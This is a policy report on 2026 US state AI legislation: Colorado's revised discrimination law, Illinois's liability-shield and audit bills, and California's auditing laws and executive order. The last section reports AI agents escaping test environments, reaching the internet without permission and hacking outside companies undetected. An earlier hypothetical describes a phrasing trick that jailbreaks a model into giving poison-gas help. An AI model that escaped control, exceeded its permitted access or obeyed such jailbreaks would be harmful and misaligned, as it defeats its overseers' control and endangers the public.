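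| Enforcement | Attorney general only; a defense for firms that find and fix violations | Attorney general only; until 2030, firms get 60 days to fix most violations |
| Start | February 1, then June 30, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

The replacement settled the disputes that had broken up earlier talks. It drops the exemption for small firms, along with the duties that exemption covered. It excludes fraud prevention from consequential decisions, as the bankers had wanted, and routine scheduling, as BSA had wanted in California.

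Vendors avoided the liability rule they had rejected in August. In a discrimination suit under existing state law, a court divides fault between developer and deployer. In the earlier example, the applicant would generally collect $70,000 from the vendor and $30,000 from the employer, and she could lose the $70,000 if the vendor were bankrupt. A developer is liable only for uses that it intended, advertised or contracted for.

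Vendors also made a concession, because the law voids any contract term that makes one side pay for the other's own discriminatory conduct. A software company with enough bargaining power could otherwise have used its standard contract to pass its share of the liability to every customer.

### One loan refusal under both laws

Suppose a finance company not covered by the old law's exemption for banks uses software to score car loan applicants. One applicant gets a low score, partly because her credit file lists a debt she has already repaid, and the software recommends refusal. A loan officer reads the recommendation and refuses the loan.

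Both laws cover this decision. Under SB 24-205, the company would have had to give her the main reasons, a chance to correct the debt, and an appeal. It would also have had to assess the software every year and check it for discrimination. Under SB 26-189, she learns within 30 days what role the software played. She can ask for its name, version and developer, and for the sources of her data. She can have the debt corrected but not the score. Where commercially reasonable, a trained person must reconsider her case and look at the underlying evidence. Lenders must already send refused applicants a notice under federal credit law, and one notice can satisfy both federal and Colorado law if it includes what Colorado requires.

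An applicant can find a mistaken debt because it appears in her own file. If the software also scores applicants from her neighborhood too low, she could discover that only by comparing many applicants. The old law required the company to make that comparison, and the new one does not.

Now suppose the loan officer reads the applicant's pay slips and credit file, decides to refuse her because her income is too low, and only then sees that the software agrees. The old law would have covered the score if it assisted the decision and could have altered it. Under the new law, the output must *materially influence* the decision, which means it must be more than a trivial factor and must actually affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people or by recommending a result. The law-firm blog Byte Back (2026) points out that the potential to affect the outcome is no longer enough. This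 refusal may therefore fall outside the law, in which case the applicant gets no explanation and no review.

Usually only the company will know which of the two cases occurred, so it matters a lot who must prove it. Weiser's office proposed two definitions of a trivial output in August 2026. Under the first, an output is trivial only if its effect on the outcome was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under the second, it is trivial unless it was a substantial factor, and companies could point to the officer's independent review, expertise and authority. Byte Back thought the second would make it easier for companies to escape the law. The October draft adopted the second definition, but it also presumes material influence whenever a decision-maker reviewed an output about a person and reached a result consistent with it. The company can rebut the presumption with evidence such as an independent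 review.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a careful loan officer and an accurate tool will often agree. They will often agree, but the presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and the lender has the records. Without it, an applicant or the attorney general would have to prove what the loan officer was thinking.

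The Chamber also wanted at least a year to comply after the state publishes the rules. It asked the state to let companies disclose their data sources by category instead of by name, and withhold the scores themselves. Consumer groups thought the draft too lenient. After the October 26 hearing, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said deployers could still use several provisions to evade responsibility. The August draft would restore a requirement the legislature had left out, that companies give specific main reasons for an adverse outcome.

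California's rules on automated decisions under its privacy law also start on January 1, 2027, and they are narrower on this point. They apply when software replaces human judgment, so they don't cover a lender whose loan officer understands the score, analyzes the other evidence and has the power to decide. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) adds in *A view from DC* that California covers only businesses above certain sizes, while Colorado has no size limit and includes nonprofits.

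### Two laws that passed over industry objections

In 2026, two years after SB 2 died, Connecticut's legislature passed another AI bill, SB 5. It became law although NetChoice had criticized it and CCIA had asked for a veto. Connecticut's CART Act, apparently SB 5 under its enacted name, took effect on October 1, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). Employers that announce mass layoffs must now disclose whether AI was involved.

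California's "No Robo Bosses Act" covers firing and discipline. Newsom vetoed the first version in October 2025 as too broad. On September 30, 2026, he signed a successor, SB 947, which business groups had also opposed. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a ban on relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss a worker. California requires a person's judgment before the worker loses the job. Colorado offers it only after the harm, if the worker asks and review is commercially reasonable. California's duty is also much narrower, since it doesn't cover hiring, lending or housing. How much it helps workers will depend on how thorough the human check must be, because a manager can approve a recommendation in seconds.

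Given these laws, industry opposition alone does not easily explain Colorado's retreat. The associations objected to bills in all three states, but the Connecticut and California bills did not impose Colorado's general duty to prevent discrimination.

### Capture by lobbyists or repair of an unworkable law?

Critics see the replacement as a surrender. Oduro, writing for the research institute Data & Society after the August delay, called Colorado a case study in how states struggle against an industry that treats all meaningful rules as a threat. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) listed what the legislature removed, including the duty of care, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. It also noted that Polis had supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation, which suggests he wanted less regulation of any kind, not only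 better drafting.

Others see the new law as a repair. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) says it moves the focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. This is nearly backwards, because the old law required companies to look for discriminatory outcomes and the new one mainly requires them to explain individual decisions. Rodriguez's remarks at the signing are better evidence of a repair. He called his 2024 law "pretty aggressive" and said he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead of my time", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

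Rodriguez and Titone offered to give up the duty of care in April 2025, before the August lobbying and a year before xAI sued, which counts against the simplest account of industry capture. The ACLU may have supported the replacement law because it liked the new rights, or because it preferred a modest law to one that the Justice Department was trying to strike down.

The removal of impact assessments is hard to explain as a repair. No company ever had to comply with the 2024 law, so nobody had shown that it was unworkable. BSA and Workday had both endorsed impact assessments. If small employers couldn't afford them, legislators could have enlarged the exemption, as SB 25-318 proposed. Instead, they abolished the assessments for everyone, including the largest banks and software companies.

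Industry pressure probably explains the removal of testing better than it explains the rest of the law. The narrower definitions addressed specific complaints, and the ban on shifting liability by contract went against large vendors' interests. The legislature kept rights that individuals can use but dropped duties that could have revealed discrimination against a whole group.

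## Two rival Illinois bills and the first audit requirement, 2026

In May 2026 Colorado stopped requiring companies to test their decision software for discrimination, and Illinois legislators voted to make the largest AI developers hire outside auditors. Legislators in California and New York had removed audit requirements from their frontier AI bills. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois bill, SB 315. A month earlier the two companies had taken opposite sides on another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have protected developers from most lawsuits after a catastrophe.

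### The liability shield in SB 3444

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on February 4, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, covered any company that had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing. Such a company would not be liable for *critical harms* that it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a report summarizing its safety tests and what it did about the risks it found.

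The bill's definition of critical harm was similar to the one in New York's original RAISE Act. It covered at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to result from a weapon of mass destruction or from a crime the model committed with no meaningful human intervention. As under SB 53, a cyberattack in which a person directed the model would probably have fallen outside the definition, leaving the developer's liability to ordinary law.

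The bill set no penalties, and developers had to publish documents only if they wanted the shield. The requirements were easy to meet. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of subjects such as testing, risk thresholds and cybersecurity. It had to state "whether and how" the company used outside assessors, so a company that used none could say so and still comply. A developer needed neither document for a new model if it expected no material difference from one it had already evaluated.

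A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify for the Illinois shield by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety code for general-purpose models, or by letting a federal agency test its models under an agreement. OpenAI's Chris Lehane had proposed the same two routes to Governor Newsom in August 2025 as ways to satisfy California's rules. By then, OpenAI had announced that it would sign the European code, so it could have obtained the shield with little extra work.

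### One disaster with and without the shield

Suppose a developer's testers find, a month before release, that an odd way of phrasing requests gets a model to help make poison gas. The company's protocol requires a manager to review such findings. The manager reviews this one, wrongly decides the trick is too obscure to matter, and approves the release. The company has published its protocol and its report on the model. A year later, a man with no training in chemistry uses the trick and releases gas in a railway station, killing 30 people and seriously injuring 90. One of the injured commuters sues the developer.

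Under ordinary negligence law, she would have to prove that a reasonably careful company would have fixed the flaw and that the fix would have prevented the attack. The developer would argue that the attacker's crime caused her injuries. She might lose, but she could demand the company's internal records, and a jury might hear the case.

Under SB 3444, her negligence claim would fail because the attack caused 120 deaths and serious injuries and the company followed its protocol before release. She could win only by showing that the company acted intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness usually means knowing of a serious danger and ignoring it, so a manager's honest misjudgment would probably not qualify. She could still sue the attacker, who is unlikely to have the money to compensate 120 families.

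The threshold of 100 victims would also have given developers less reason to prevent the worst disasters than to prevent somewhat smaller ones. If the gas had killed or seriously injured 99 people, the shield would not have applied. With average damages of $2 million a victim, a negligent developer could have owed $198 million for 99 victims and nothing for 100.

The shield depended only on whether the company followed its protocol before release. If it had discovered the trick six months after release and carelessly failed to fix it, the company would have kept its protection unless a court found the failure reckless.

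### OpenAI and Anthropic take sides in April

Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reported OpenAI's reasons for backing the bill. A spokesperson told Wired that the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm from advanced systems while getting the technology to people and businesses. The company told Fortune that it supported better transparency and risk reduction, and hoped state laws would inform a national framework. OpenAI did not explain in either statement why developers needed protection from lawsuits.

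One argument for limiting liability is that a company that could owe unlimited damages for a stranger's crime may be unable to buy insurance and may withhold a useful product. Federal law has limited nuclear operators' liability since 1957 for similar reasons, but it also makes them carry insurance and share the cost of a large accident. SB 3444 created no fund for victims, so the victims or taxpayers would have borne the loss.

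Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind usually does not matter when its highly dangerous activity causes harm. Courts may not treat AI development that way, in which case victims would have to prove negligence, but the shield would still have greatly weakened their claims. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get nearly total protection in exchange for weak requirements.

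Anthropic opposed SB 3444 in mid-April. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called the bill "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." That slightly overstated its effect, since developers would have remained liable for reckless conduct and for smaller disasters. But Anthropic's opposition was consistent with its position in California in 2024, when it asked legislators to rely mainly on liability after a disaster instead of penalties beforehand. The Illinois bill would have removed much of that liability without adding any penalties.

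Anthropic supported SB 3261 instead. According to Munis, that bill required developers to publish a public safety and child protection plan, and created an incident reporting system. It also made a developer liable if its model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. The bill's proposed findings included the same reason California's legislators had given, that developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent.

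### How SB 315 came together

SB 315 began in January 2025 as a technical change to a lending law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*. On May 13, 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, announced a plan to use the bill for frontier AI. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* traces the new text to SB 3261, although the final act omits that bill's child-protection duties.

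Representative Daniel Didech had already proposed audits in February 2025, when he introduced HB 3506, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025). It would have made developers hire a "reputable third-party auditor" every year. He included audits again in HB 4705, the Illinois General Assembly's draft *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*.

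At the committee hearing on May 13, Senate Republican leader John Curran complained that nothing in SB 315 would "prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor." A Capitol News Illinois report carried by CNHI describes the amendments that followed a week later. They:

- specified who could audit, what the audit had to include and how auditors would protect proprietary information
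- moved the main deadline from 2027 to 2028
- added requirements to the safety framework
- made large developers register with the state and pay fees
- clarified that the act created no civil liability

CNHI attributes the amendments jointly to the state's emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans, and does not list OpenAI. It does not say who requested each change, so Anthropic's particular requests are unknown. Curran's complaint very probably led to the rules on auditors' qualifications, and the agency had an obvious interest in fees to pay for its new work.

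The Senate passed SB 315 on May 21 by 52 votes to 5. The next day it sent the rival bill, SB 3444, back to the Assignments committee (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*). The House passed SB 315 on May 27 by 110 to 0 (Rewind 93.5, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). Google, xAI and Meta gave no comment to NBC News (Perlo, 2026, *USA*). Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6. He told reporters that Congress should have passed similar legislation but that many of its members were "captive to special interests" (Daily Herald).

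### What the law requires

The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes its definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and catastrophic risk from California's SB 53, and adds New York's shorter reporting deadline and registration system. The table compares it with SB 3444.

| Subject | SB 3444, not enacted | SB 315, enacted |
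|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Voluntary, in exchange for the shield | Required of large developers from 2028 |
| Outside checks | Company states whether and how it uses them | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| Incident reports | None | Within 72 hours; within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | No provisions | Ban on retaliation; anonymous internal channel at large developers |
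| Lawsuits after a disaster | Blocked unless the developer acted intentionally or recklessly | Existing rights unchanged; no new right to sue |
| Penalties | None | Up to $1 million for a first violation, then up to $3 million |
| Other ways to comply | European code, federal testing agreement or a similar state law | A designated federal standard, which must also require audits |
| Overlapping federal rules | The act lapses | The act has no such clause |

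In the poison gas example, the commuter could still sue for negligence under SB 315, but not over a breach of the act itself. If an auditor had found that the company skipped its required reviews, however, the published report could help her lawyers.

As in New York, the 72 hours begin when a developer reasonably believes that a critical safety incident has occurred. The developer must report to both the emergency agency and the attorney general.

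The whistleblower section protects the same category of safety staff as California's SB 53. Large developers must send a monthly update to anyone who reports a danger through the internal channel, and must share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any who are accused. But the act's list of punishable violations does not include retaliation, and the act creates no private right of action, whereas SB 53 lets protected employees sue. A dismissed employee would probably have to rely on Illinois's Whistleblower Act, which remains in force.

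The fines are small for the companies concerned. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $47 billion by late May. At that rate, the maximum fine for a repeat violation equals about 34 minutes of revenue. A published report that a lab had broken its own safety rules could hurt it more than the fine, through lost customers or political support.

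### Who may audit, and what the auditor checks

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", which includes having hired people with "technical expertise in the safety of frontier models", but does not need a license or the state's approval. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit but may not make payment depend on the result.

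Auditors must get access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. A developer may require them to read the material on its premises and forbid them to copy it. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state. The state can ask for access to the report, but the text allows redactions in that version too.

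Law firms have described the scope of the audit differently. Crowell & Moring told clients in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) that auditors would examine "model risks and mitigations". Levi, Ridgway and colleagues wrote in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that auditors would check compliance with the act's obligations. The statute is narrower than either description, requiring an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10. That section covers the framework, the reports on new models, the summaries of internal risks and the ban on misleading statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections.

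The auditor's report must state whether the developer "has substantially complied", describe any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the plan. The auditor does not have to test a model or judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

If a lab promises that outside biologists will test every new model before release, then skips the test for one of the four models it releases that year, the auditor must report the missed test and the attorney general can seek a fine. A second lab that promises to consider outside testing where appropriate, and never uses it, would pass this part of the audit despite having tested less.

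OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains promises of both kinds. The company commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels until it has added enough safeguards, and to document why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. An auditor can ask for that document and check its date against the release. But OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a dangerous capability through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and an auditor can do little more than confirm that OpenAI made that judgment.

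The audit therefore mostly tests whether a company follows its own plan. The ban on misleading statements comes closest to a test of safety. It forbids developers from making materially false statements about the catastrophic risk from their models, and auditors must check compliance with it. If a lab published a claim that its model could not help anyone make a weapon while its internal tests showed otherwise, an auditor who read those tests would have to report the problem. A lab with weak safeguards would still comply with the ban if it made no false statements about the risk.

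### The dispute over whether audits are possible

NetChoice (2026) told a House committee on May 26 that the audit requirement was impossible to meet and that companies would be fined for failing to meet it. The law requires audits consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but NetChoice said that nobody had written such standards for frontier model safety and that no organization certified or licensed auditors. It asked legislators to remove the requirement, or at least to study whether the necessary expertise existed before imposing it.

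On May 20, after the amendments had clarified who could audit, Ninia Linero of TechNet similarly told senators that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. CCIA and Chamber of Progress also opposed the bill.

In *Show Your Work* (2026), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied that companies and auditors have until 2028 to develop methods, and that the requirement itself will encourage them to do so. It also argued that the audit is modest, because it checks a developer's compliance with its own framework and leaves to others the harder question of how safe a model is. The center conceded that auditors cannot meaningfully check vague commitments, and wanted the emergency agency to issue guidance on what counts as an adequate audit.

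The second reply answers much of the objection. Auditors in other fields already check whether companies follow their own procedures. According to OpenAI's framework, the company's security program undergoes SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which outside accountants test whether controls worked as described over a period of months. An auditor could use much the same method to check whether a lab held its promised safety reviews. NetChoice's objection about consistency is stronger. Without shared standards, two auditors could disagree about what "substantially complied" means, and a developer can choose the more lenient one.

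The extra year may also give auditors less practice than it seems to. Developers must start following a published framework on January 1, 2028, the same day the audit requirement takes effect, so the first auditors will have little history under Illinois law to examine. The text does not set a date in 2028 by which they must finish. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before the law requires one.

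NetChoice's complaints about vague wording were weaker. It objected to a ban on deploying models that pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", and asked whether a 0.1% or 0.01% chance of disaster would be reasonable. The enacted text contains neither that ban nor the child-safety definition NetChoice criticized, which resembles language in SB 3261. NetChoice seems to have worked partly from an earlier version, as opponents of New York's RAISE Act did in 2025. The act does contain the phrase "meaningful human oversight", but developers already had to interpret the same words under California's law.

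Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, the lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, argued that audits would be expensive for startups with few or no lawyers. Only companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue need an audit, but Kudon said that would not be much money as AI companies grew, and the act does not raise the revenue threshold over time. Crowell & Moring cites a projection that the number of models above the computation threshold will rise from about 30 in 2027 to more than 200 by 2030. The audit rule may therefore cover more companies than legislators expected, though all of them would have enough revenue to hire lawyers.

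Kudon also objected that Illinois was breaking an understanding that three states would follow the same framework. Audits did make the laws less uniform, which appealed to safety advocates. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project told Transformer that stronger state laws would give advocates "a stronger hand to play" in federal negotiations.

### When and why OpenAI changed its position

OpenAI backed SB 3444 in April and switched its support to SB 315 within about a month. In the week of May 13, when Edly-Allen announced SB 315, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer endorsed the new bill in written testimony to the Illinois Senate and wrote that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." Transformer, which published the testimony, thought this was the first time OpenAI had endorsed third-party audits in a state bill.

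Niedermeyer said OpenAI had supported SB 3444 because the bill contributed to a coordinated approach to frontier safety and a path toward national standards. She wrote that the company had been silent on the shield and that some people had mistaken this for an endorsement. An OpenAI spokesperson said that getting legislation right was an iterative process.

The explanation is hard to accept as it stands. A supporter of SB 3444 would find the shield hard to overlook, because every other provision either set a condition for it or defined its terms, and without it the bill would have required nothing of developers. The sponsor had also described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI." The overlap with Lehane's 2025 proposal supports that description, but it does not show who wrote the shield, because Lehane had asked California only for easier compliance.

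OpenAI changed its position partly because it wanted state laws to match. Its officials call this strategy "reverse federalism", a phrase Lehane (2026) used in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* after the signing. SB 315 served that aim much better than SB 3444 because it shared most of its text with the California and New York laws. According to Crowell & Moring, the company praised SB 315 as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country". But wanting uniform laws does not explain why OpenAI accepted audits, which neither California nor New York required.

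Criticism of SB 3444 probably also mattered. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had called it a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time", and OpenAI's main rival had publicly opposed it. Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, suggested that OpenAI might have gained a new appreciation of the stakes, or that Lehane might simply be "reading the room." That same week, OpenAI called for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop auditing standards. This is some evidence that its interest in audits was real, and it also addresses the gap NetChoice had complained about.

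OpenAI may have found the audits acceptable because it would write the plan that auditors checked. It published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, the day after the House vote. Crowell & Moring called the framework "expressly designed to align with the requirements of these three states", but its introduction names only California's law and the European code, and OpenAI's announcement (2026) also mentions those two and not Illinois. The framework shows that OpenAI already had to write most of what Illinois would require, but not that the company wrote it for Illinois or because of the Illinois bill.

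OpenAI has not publicly said who proposed the shield, or explained why it testified for a bill whose main provision it says it did not support. Anthropic's move toward audits has attracted less attention. In September 2025 it endorsed SB 53 without asking California to restore the audits that Senator Wiener had just removed. It gave no public reason for its different position in Illinois beyond the general value of "enforceable accountability" as models grow more powerful.

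## California and Massachusetts after the Illinois law, June to December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, the Illinois law that makes the largest AI developers hire outside auditors. But OpenAI wanted other states to copy the existing laws without adding to them, while Anthropic backed a Massachusetts proposal that went further. In California, Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on September 9. Nine days later, after AI agents had attacked outside companies, he ordered a study of measures he had rejected when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

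### Matching laws or stricter laws

OpenAI set out its strategy on July 15, nine days after Illinois enacted SB 315. Chris Lehane called it *reverse federalism*: states pass laws that mirror one another until they amount to a national standard, which Congress can then adopt. Lehane named three elements that every state law should share:

- a published safety framework, with risk assessments and their results
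- reports of serious safety incidents
- independent audits

Lehane thought anything more risked "policy creep" and a patchwork of rules that would divert developers' resources from safety. He also thought states should not manage major national-security risks or carry out highly technical reviews, because federal experts have more resources and access to classified systems. He wanted states to keep experimenting in other areas, such as protecting young people, electricity policy and AI education.

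In 2024 OpenAI had wanted to leave catastrophic risk to the federal government, but it was now encouraging states to legislate on it, provided they all passed much the same law. A useful addition is hard to distinguish from policy creep, though. Illinois's audits had departed from the California and New York laws, and Lehane wrote that Illinois had "complemented" them. He gave no general test for whether a new provision would complement existing laws or add to the patchwork.

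Anthropic had moved in the other direction. In 2024 it expected that the law would eventually require some outside testing, but thought companies and governments should first experiment to find out what worked. In a June 2026 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was time to "go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation of AI." The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis of one of the California auditing bills, quotes the essay at length. Amodei compared AI models to airplanes, which must pass inspection before they fly. He wanted qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, regulators could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

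Anthropic's endorsements of state bills followed the same course. In 2025 it endorsed California's SB 53, which did not require outside audits. It then endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which did, and the Massachusetts proposal, which would require outside assessments of the models themselves.

### The Massachusetts evaluator proposal

State Senator Barry Finegold sponsored the proposal, which is one section of a large economic development bill. It would make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess their models' catastrophic risks, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

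An Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company followed its own published plan. A Massachusetts evaluator would assess the model's abilities and could conclude that it is dangerous regardless of what the company's plan permits. Evaluations would also take place three times as often as the Illinois audits.

Anthropic supported the proposal, while Google and OpenAI opposed it. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, described it as an attempt to set the country's strictest state safeguards. Lehane's argument for federal testing has some merit, because judging whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon may require classified knowledge that a private evaluator lacks. The argument is weaker for hacking or for agents that escape their developers' control, because outside specialists can test for these risks without a security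 clearance.

The proposal had not become law by early December. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the House passed the economic development bill, which had no rules on frontier AI, by 148 to 2 on July 8. On July 24, the Senate substituted its own text, which included Finegold's section. The House refused the substitute, and on July 30 each chamber appointed three legislators to negotiate a common version. Finegold is one of them.

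Massachusetts House and Senate negotiators were still working on the bill on December 3. Aaron Michlewitz, who leads for the House, said legislators might not finish all twelve bills then under negotiation, while his Senate counterpart, Michael Rodrigues, was optimistic. The session ends on January 5, 2027, and unfinished bills do not carry over. The House could also agree to the rest of the bill on condition that the Senate drop the AI section, so the AI proposal could fail without a vote on its merits.

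### SB 813 and AB 1405 in California

The committee's analysis lists four California bills, including SB 53, that lost requirements for outside audits in the legislature. It attributes this mainly to the lack of a system for deciding who may audit, by what standards, and how to keep auditors independent. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, create that system without requiring anyone to use it.

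California's AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public registry of auditors. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit". Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) gives the definition as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. The law also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

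SB 813 creates a second, more demanding category, the *independent verification organization*, which must have enough technical expertise to review AI systems for safety risks and recommend ways to reduce them. An ordinary auditor might check that a company kept the records a law requires, while a verification organization would assess whether the company's AI system is safe. The July version reflected this difference in two tiers of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for systems that substantially exceed it.

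A company can decline both kinds of review. The July text also ruled out liability based solely on failing to meet a standard. It made an audit relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm, so passing one would not give a company the kind of protection that SB 3444 would have offered in Illinois.

The July analysis lists no frontier lab on either side of SB 813. The bill's supporters included its sponsor, Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, and the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body. TechNet opposed it, warning that Ohio and Connecticut were developing their own approaches and that companies could face conflicting sets of "best practices". The California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless amended, doubting that the seven-member commission then proposed could understand AI in every field, including medicine, finance and transportation. It also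 asked whether the standards would become requirements in practice without the state's normal rulemaking process. The enacted law gives the work to the Government Operations Agency, which may ease the concern about expertise.

BSA also opposed both bills. It argued that California was building its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

TechNet's complaint about conflict is weak as long as the standards are voluntary, because a company that ignores them breaks no law. The Chamber's concern is more realistic, since courts and large customers might come to expect a voluntary certificate. But the Chamber, TechNet and CCIA had earlier opposed AB 1405 partly by arguing that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked professional standards. That argument left them in a poor position to oppose a bill meant to create such standards, unless they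 could show that another body would soon do so.

OpenAI announced support for both measures on September 9, the day Newsom signed them. It would have preferred a federal requirement, according to CIO Dive, but said California could help "establish the rules of the road" for a national system.

The two laws affect OpenAI and BSA's members differently. OpenAI must hire an auditor under Illinois law from 2028, so it benefits if qualified auditors exist by then. BSA represents firms that mostly sell business software, and AB 1405 covers audits under any state law, not only laws on frontier models. Another Bauer-Kahan bill, AB 1018, which was awaiting a Senate vote in July, would have required developers of software for consequential decisions to hire outside auditors. A state registry would make such a requirement easier to pass. BSA had long supported letting companies assess their own software,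 which is probably part of why it resisted the registry.

### Companion chatbots and biological threats

OpenAI endorsed two other California bills at the same time, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. One would protect children who use companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner. The other would require AI models to follow federal screening standards meant to prevent people from using AI to create biological threats.

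Both suited Lehane's strategy, since he had left youth protection to the states and the screening bill relied on a federal standard. The chatbot bill was presumably AB 2023 or its twin, SB 1119. As of July, these bills would have required each chatbot operator to undergo a yearly independent audit under professional standards written by the attorney general. Newsom had vetoed a stricter chatbot bill, AB 1064, in October 2025.

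California enacted new restrictions on chatbots in September 2026, and on September 10 Newsom signed thirteen bills on protecting children from technology. Two omissions suggest, but do not prove, that the screening bill did not become law. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November press release, lists the areas of AI policy that state laws cover, including children and companion chatbots but not biological threats. Newsom's September order cites attempts to make bioweapons with AI but mentions no state law on biological threats.

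### The hacks and the September 18 order

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its AI agents had escaped a test environment, reached the internet without permission and hacked another technology company. Newsom's officials said the incident did not trigger SB 53, according to Mission Local. The law's reporting rules depend largely on whether someone dies or is injured, so they may not cover an agent that breaks into a company's computers, even when its developer has lost control of it.

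Alarm about AI grew in September. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of tests and attacked outside websites and companies. A researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that the technology could "kill all humans", and former colleagues agreed. Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, and several other industry leaders endorsed the call. President Trump dismissed such calls as a "conspiracy".

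Newsom responded with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on September 18. It cites agents that hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months, as well as the attempts to make bioweapons. The order moves the deadline for the auditor registry from January 2029 to December 2027, and gives the Government Operations Agency until May 2027 to publish its criteria for verification organizations. It also told the agency to study four changes to state law by November 16:

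- placing verification organizations inside the labs of large frontier developers for periodic audits and evaluations
- having outsiders verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies must already produce
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works
- making companies report loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer

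The order told state officials to study these ideas, but only the legislature could turn them into duties for companies. Four experts advised the agency, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI governance. The recommendations came out on November 18.

The table compares them with SB 1047. The last column is based on the Governor of California's release and Johnson (2026), *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

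| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Order of September 18, 2026 | Recommendations of November 18, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must be able to shut down a model | Study a kill switch that outsiders check | Developers must show they can do it; the state can order a shutdown in an emergency |
| Yearly outside audit | Study evaluators working inside the labs | Mandatory checks during training, development and deployment, by auditors the state licenses |
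| Incident reports within 72 hours | Study adding loss-of-control incidents | A wider range of incidents; critical ones within 48 hours |
| Rules from a state agency | Not mentioned | Baseline safety standards set by the state |
| Protection for contractors who report dangers | Not mentioned | Protection for contractors and former employees |
| Duty of reasonable care, and a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of mass harm | Not mentioned | Neither is in the governor's summary |
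| Identity checks on customers who buy large amounts of computing power | Not mentioned | Not in the governor's summary |

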